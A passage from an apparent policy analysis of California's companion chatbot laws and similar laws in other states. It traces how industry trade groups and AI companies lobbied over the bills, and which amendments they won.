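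In 2026 CalChamber and CCIA praised AB 2023 and SB 1119 for using an age signal that another California law, AB 1043, already required. Under that law, the operating system collects a user's age at account setup and sends apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The chatbot company does not need to see an identity document. The brackets also weaken one of the coalition's complaints about AB 2023, that no single AI notice could suit both a small child and a 17-year-old. An operator that receives the signal can write a different notice for each bracket.

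The signal works less well for people who use a chatbot through a web browser. Eichen and Leong explain that for these users, operators must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement. An operator can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children, which many adults would dislike. The groups' privacy warning still applies to some web users, although cryptographic methods can confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else.

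SB 1119 also carries a constitutional risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a case brought by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, courts blocked California's earlier law on designing online services for children. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's staff attributed the ruling partly to that law's age estimation and impact assessment requirements. SB 1119 has similar requirements, but the staff's review of its constitutionality discussed only its notices and disclosures, which they expected courts to uphold.

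### Twelve states, one product

The industry uses the word "patchwork" for state laws that set different rules for the same product. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1, 2026, nine days before Newsom signed SB 1119. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

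| Duty | Usual rule | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the chatbot is AI | All 12 states require clear disclosure | Washington also makes providers prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user |
| Identifying minors | In most states, a provider's duties toward minors begin once it knows or should realize that someone is under 18 | Colorado requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age; Georgia does so in some cases |
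| Responding to suicidal users | All 12 states require providers to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help | Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practices, if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts |

A company could meet most of these duties with one product built to the strictest rule. A chatbot that never claims to be human would comply with Washington's law without violating other states' laws. A crisis protocol that meets Oregon's requirements would exceed those of a state that requires only a referral, but the company would still have to check details such as which other harms each state's protocol must cover. Eichen and Leong report that, judging by Colorado's draft regulations, largely the same age-estimation methods should satisfy both California and Colorado.

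Connecticut is the main exception. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. This test is similar to the one in the vetoed AB 1064 and raises the same problem, because precautions that satisfy California might not satisfy Connecticut. A cautious company might therefore give minors in Connecticut a more limited chatbot, or none.

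The laws also differ in which products they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, even if they do not sustain a relationship with the user. Hawaii lacks the exceptions for business and other narrow uses that the other 11 states provide. A company that offered the same chatbot in every state would still have to file paperwork, such as the annual crisis-referral reports that California requires from July 2027. Complying with the differing laws is a real expense, especially for small companies with few lawyers, but outside Connecticut it does not seem to require a different chatbot for each state.

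The April coalition asked California to take "a longer view" and learn from SB 243 before passing another law. In support, it wrongly said that SB 243 would take effect in July 2027. The law had been in force since January 2026, and only its reporting duty starts in 2027. The American Innovators Network got the date right and argued that lawmakers should at least wait for the first reports. Waiting would have produced better evidence, but the reports mainly cover suicide prevention and would include little about romantic role-play or excessive use. In June the CalChamber coalition made the more modest request that existing chatbots get extra time to comply.

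The April letter also noted that other states were copying SB 243, which makes the patchwork of state laws less of a problem. The legislators behind SB 1119 hope other states will copy it too. Senator Steve Padilla called the bill a potential "national blueprint" in his office's *A Victory for Children*.

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. CalChamber and CCIA did not ask for preemption in their 2026 letters to California's legislators, who have no power to enact it. Preemption would help companies only if the federal rules replaced stricter state ones. If Congress set a national minimum and let states go further, Connecticut could keep its test.

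## Which amendments changed the groups' positions

Lawmakers amended most of these bills heavily, and the trade groups often welcomed a change but still opposed the bill. The clearest case of a group softening its position after amendments is CCIA on SB 243, though it never formally endorsed the bill.

### SB 243

CCIA testified against SB 243 in July 2025, when the bill was much stricter. The California Legislature's analysis for that hearing describes a draft that differed from the eventual law in several ways:

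| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Regular audits, with a public summary | None |
| Engagement | Reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | No such rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users who might otherwise be misled, and for known minors |
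| Exemptions | Customer service only | Also business operations, productivity tools, some video game characters and some voice assistants |
| Annual reports on suicide risk | Required | Required from July 2027 |

TechNet later wrote that lawmakers removed the audits after the industry showed how burdensome they would be and how much confidential information they could expose. The delay was a smaller concession because it affected only the annual reports.

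On September 9, the day before the Assembly vote, CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) described SB 243 as "more targeted" than AB 1064. Aodhan Downey, CCIA's western states policy manager, said SB 243 set standards that would make chatbots safer for children without "an overbroad ban on AI products". LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reported that CCIA eventually supported the bill.

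CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber probably did not go as far as supporting the bill. Senate staff still listed them as opponents on September 10 in the California Legislature's final analysis. That list may have been out of date, because the same document includes an Electronic Frontier Foundation argument against a rule on unpredictable rewards that lawmakers had already removed. CCIA's own statement also wrongly described the rule as part of the bill.

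CCIA's requests to the governor are better evidence. Its state policy director, Megan Stokes, told the Daily Journal on September 12 that CCIA would seek a veto of AB 1064. A month later, CCIA (2025) was still urging Newsom to veto AB 1064 and one other bill, but not SB 243, which he signed that day. CCIA had apparently stopped fighting SB 243 and preferred it to AB 1064. The comparison with AB 1064 may have influenced CCIA's position as much as the amendments did, since SB 243's final exemptions still didn't mention tutoring software, one of CCIA's main concerns in July.

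No amendment resolved TechNet's main objection, that the definition covered general-purpose models. Stokes said she believed TechNet would ask for a veto of SB 243, but TechNet did not respond to the newspaper, so this is unconfirmed. CalChamber also stayed on the list of opponents.

SB 243 lost some of its original supporters because of the changes. Another California Legislature analysis listed Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics as supporters in July, but neither was on the September list. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, backed AB 1064 instead. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, said that after industry pressure SB 243 was "basically a Nothing Burger." OpenAI praised Newsom for signing the bill. The pediatricians' absence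 is harder to interpret, because an organization can drop off a list without withdrawing its support.

### AB 1064

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan also made large concessions on AB 1064, but the trade groups did not change their position. The September amendments narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. The new definition drew on a New York law to make the states' rules more uniform, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Common Sense Media and its allies attributed the narrower scope to California's budget problems, not to the industry's objections.

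Two weeks later, in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), the coalition acknowledged that the amendments "generally improve the pre-existing language." It welcomed the narrower definition and the exemption for customer service and internal business chatbots. It still objected to the definition's breadth, the foreseeability test, the treatment of older teenagers and the private right of action.

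Some of the coalition's remaining complaints did not fit the amended bill. It warned that a tech support chatbot might be covered, although the new definition exempted chatbots used solely for customer service or technical assistance. It also called the bill's knowledge standards unreasonable, but until 2027 the restrictions would have applied only to users whom an operator actually knew to be children. After that, an operator would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child.

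The coalition said it had offered Bauer-Kahan alternative language and shown it to groups outside the technology industry, but the two sides had not agreed. It asked Newsom to veto the bill "in its current form" so that lawmakers could refine it the following year. The coalition's letter did not include the alternative language, so it is unclear whether the groups would have accepted any version that restricted minors' access.

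### The 2026 bills

Padilla did not restore the "reasonable measures" standard to SB 300 before the bill stalled, so TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA had no reason to drop their opposition. They got the standard they wanted in SB 1119 instead.

The California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA took a softer position on AB 2023 and SB 1119, opposing both unless amended. In the Chamber's April letter, the coalition called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction", partly because of the bill's graded protections and its reuse of AB 1043's age signals.

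The coalition also praised lawmakers for keeping the issue in the legislature, in contrast to the ballot proposals of the previous winter. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had only put their ballot campaign on hold, and the possibility of a measure probably made the bills more attractive to the trade groups. The groups could negotiate over a bill at every hearing, but they would have had much less influence over a measure that those two sponsors had written.

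That spring, lawmakers tied AB 2023's privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, as the coalition had requested for SB 1119, and replaced "user" with "child user" in most places. They also deleted a clause that would have let the attorney general share audit reports with advocacy groups. In the California Chamber of Commerce's June letter, the coalition welcomed these changes but kept its position. It still objected to the emotional harm category and to sharing audit information with researchers. It also complained that one amendment had made the bill worse by requiring companies to mitigate all child safety risks, not just those their assessments had identified.

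TechNet wrote separately about SB 1119, arguing that it conflicted with SB 243, according to extracts the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July. TechNet said operators would have to follow two standards for reminding minors that they were talking to AI, two suicide protocols, and two definitions of forbidden sexual content. Committee staff suggested that Padilla align the two laws. TechNet also objected to the return of audits and to fixed limits on how long minors could use a chatbot. It said the rules had to suit a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for schoolwork as well as a child using a companion app.

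On July 1, the committee listed TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA as opposed unless amended. The California Senate floor analysis in May had listed all three simply as opponents, but it did not separate conditional from outright opposition, so the difference does not show that they had softened. The May list also included the Children's Advocacy Institute, which considered the bill too weak.

### What the groups obtained in SB 1119

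Lawmakers made their most important concessions after July 1. On that date, the bill still required annual audits and annual risk assessments, allowed punitive damages, and let the attorney general share audit reports with researchers. The enacted text, published on GovBuddy, changed all four provisions. The table compares the main requests and objections with the final law.

| What the groups wanted | SB 1119 as enacted | Result |
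|---|---|---|
| New risk assessments only after a material change | Required before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot | Granted |
| No punitive damages | Not listed as a remedy | Granted |
| No separate violation for each missed AI notice | No longer specified | Granted, though courts must decide how to count violations |
| No sharing of company audit reports with outside researchers | The attorney general must keep reports confidential; operators publish a high-level summary | Granted |
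| Remove emotional harm or define it more clearly | Still part of risk assessments, but a child who sues must show "serious emotional distress" | Partly granted |
| Replace the term "excessively sycophantic" with a clearer rule | Covers praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" | Partly granted |
| Limit violations to the duties most closely tied to harm | Families can sue only over named duties | Partly granted |
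| Align the bill with SB 243 | Ends SB 243's special duties toward known minors but keeps its suicide protocol | Partly granted |
| Audits only after evidence of serious risk or repeated violations | Audits every two years | Refused |
| No public penalties without proof of harm | Penalties do not depend on proof of harm | Refused |
| No fixed time limits | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Refused |
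| A definition that leaves out general-purpose chatbots | Keeps SB 243's definition | Refused |

The amendments kept the audit requirement but eased it by lengthening the audit cycle. The May version required an audit every year, with the first due within 180 days of the attorney general's regulations. The longer cycle cannot be credited to the trade groups alone, because Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, had also recommended it.

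Some default settings became more flexible and others stricter. The law gives users aged 16 and over some latitude on chatbot memory, which partly addresses TechNet's complaint about treating all minors alike. TechNet had also objected to a ban on push notifications overnight and during school hours, but the Office of Senator Steve Padilla describes the final default as no notifications at all. The office also advertised privacy protections that go well beyond existing California law, despite the coalition's objections to new restrictions on children's data.

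It is unclear whether these concessions led any of the three groups to drop their opposition before the final votes on August 31, because their July positions predate most of the concessions. Assemblymember Wicks said the authors had negotiated for months but "held the line on the essential safeguards".

### The companies' own negotiations

Technology companies also bargained directly with the bill's three authors. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with all three and that the talks sometimes became heated. OpenAI argued that chatbots differ from social media because they have no endless scroll, and that most teenagers use them for specific projects. After the bill passed, O'Leary said OpenAI was "happy to support" it.

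OpenAI's support was a marked change from 2025, when it argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and excessive compliance costs. OpenAI accepted a law that covers ChatGPT, while TechNet was still objecting in July to the inclusion of general-purpose systems. OpenAI is a member of Chamber of Progress, but its support does not establish that group's position.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. OpenAI had reason to emphasize the other companies' role, since critics of its ballot measure had accused it of writing its own regulations. A person familiar with the negotiations would not disclose which points were most contentious, so particular amendments are difficult to trace to one company or trade group.

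The exception is Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and does not allow users under 18. Forlini reported that Anthropic negotiated an exemption on that basis. Exempt companies must still publish how they keep minors out. CalChamber and CCIA had made a similar argument about AB 2023 in June, objecting that its definition of an operator could cover services meant only for adults. Other companies can use the exemption too, such as Character.AI, which announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18.

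### Similar bills in other states

Google had more success in some other states, where lawmakers considered bills with broader exemptions than California's. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with Oregon's SB 1546, which the state's legislature had just passed. The six bills had much the same structure as Oregon's but added limits that favored the industry.

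All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. Meta, for instance, offers chatbots inside Facebook and Instagram, so a teenager could have the same conversation there as in a stand-alone app without the same legal protections. The exemption could also help Google, which has many services that can include a chatbot. It would be less useful to a company whose main product is its chatbot. There is no obvious safety reason for the distinction, since the risk to a child comes from the conversation and not from the app.

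Unlike California's two laws, the strictest of these bills allowed no private suits and left enforcement to the state attorney general. This protects companies from frivolous suits, but Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI regulation, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff and money to enforce such laws.

Another dispute was over which minors the bills would protect. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor before certain duties applied. Arizona's protected only minors with accounts, which would leave out a child using a free chatbot without registering. Jaisimha called such wording a "technical loophole". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who wanted a different bill in Hawaii, feared that legislators would believe they had solved the problem while minors remained unprotected.

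Chamber of Progress objected to the standards for the opposite reason. Koustubh Bagchi, its vice president for US policy, said companies could not verify that a user was a minor without invading people's privacy. This objection is weak against an actual knowledge standard, which does not require a company to investigate anyone's age. It is stronger against "reasonable certainty", because a company might monitor users' behavior to decide whether it was certain enough.

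Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. Marjorie Connolly of Tech Oversight accused technology lobbyists of supplying complete bills and using other groups to make the bills appear to have local support. Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

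Six months later, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some had become law with language exempting most of the popular chatbots. NPR also found that bills in states including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates considered friendly to the industry.

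The March drafts do not reliably show what every state enacted. Colorado lawmakers were already discussing whether to remove the carve-outs. Nebraska's bill seemed likely to die in committee, yet the state had a companion chatbot law by September.

The table below gives the trade groups' last known positions. "Not found" does not mean that a group was neutral.

| Bill | TechNet | CCIA | CalChamber | Chamber of Progress |
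|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Opposed; veto request unconfirmed | Listed as opposed, but praised the bill in September 2025 | Opposed | Praised the bill in August 2025; formal position not found |
| AB 1064 | Opposed; requested veto | Opposed; requested veto | Opposed; requested veto | Opposed in an op-ed; veto request not found |
| SB 300 | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Not found |
| AB 2023 | Not found | Oppose unless amended, June 2026 | Oppose unless amended, June 2026 | Not found |
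| SB 1119 | Oppose unless amended, July 2026; final position not found | Oppose unless amended, July 2026; final position not found | Oppose unless amended, July 2026; final position not found | Not found |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Objected to the knowledge standard, March 2026; formal position not found |
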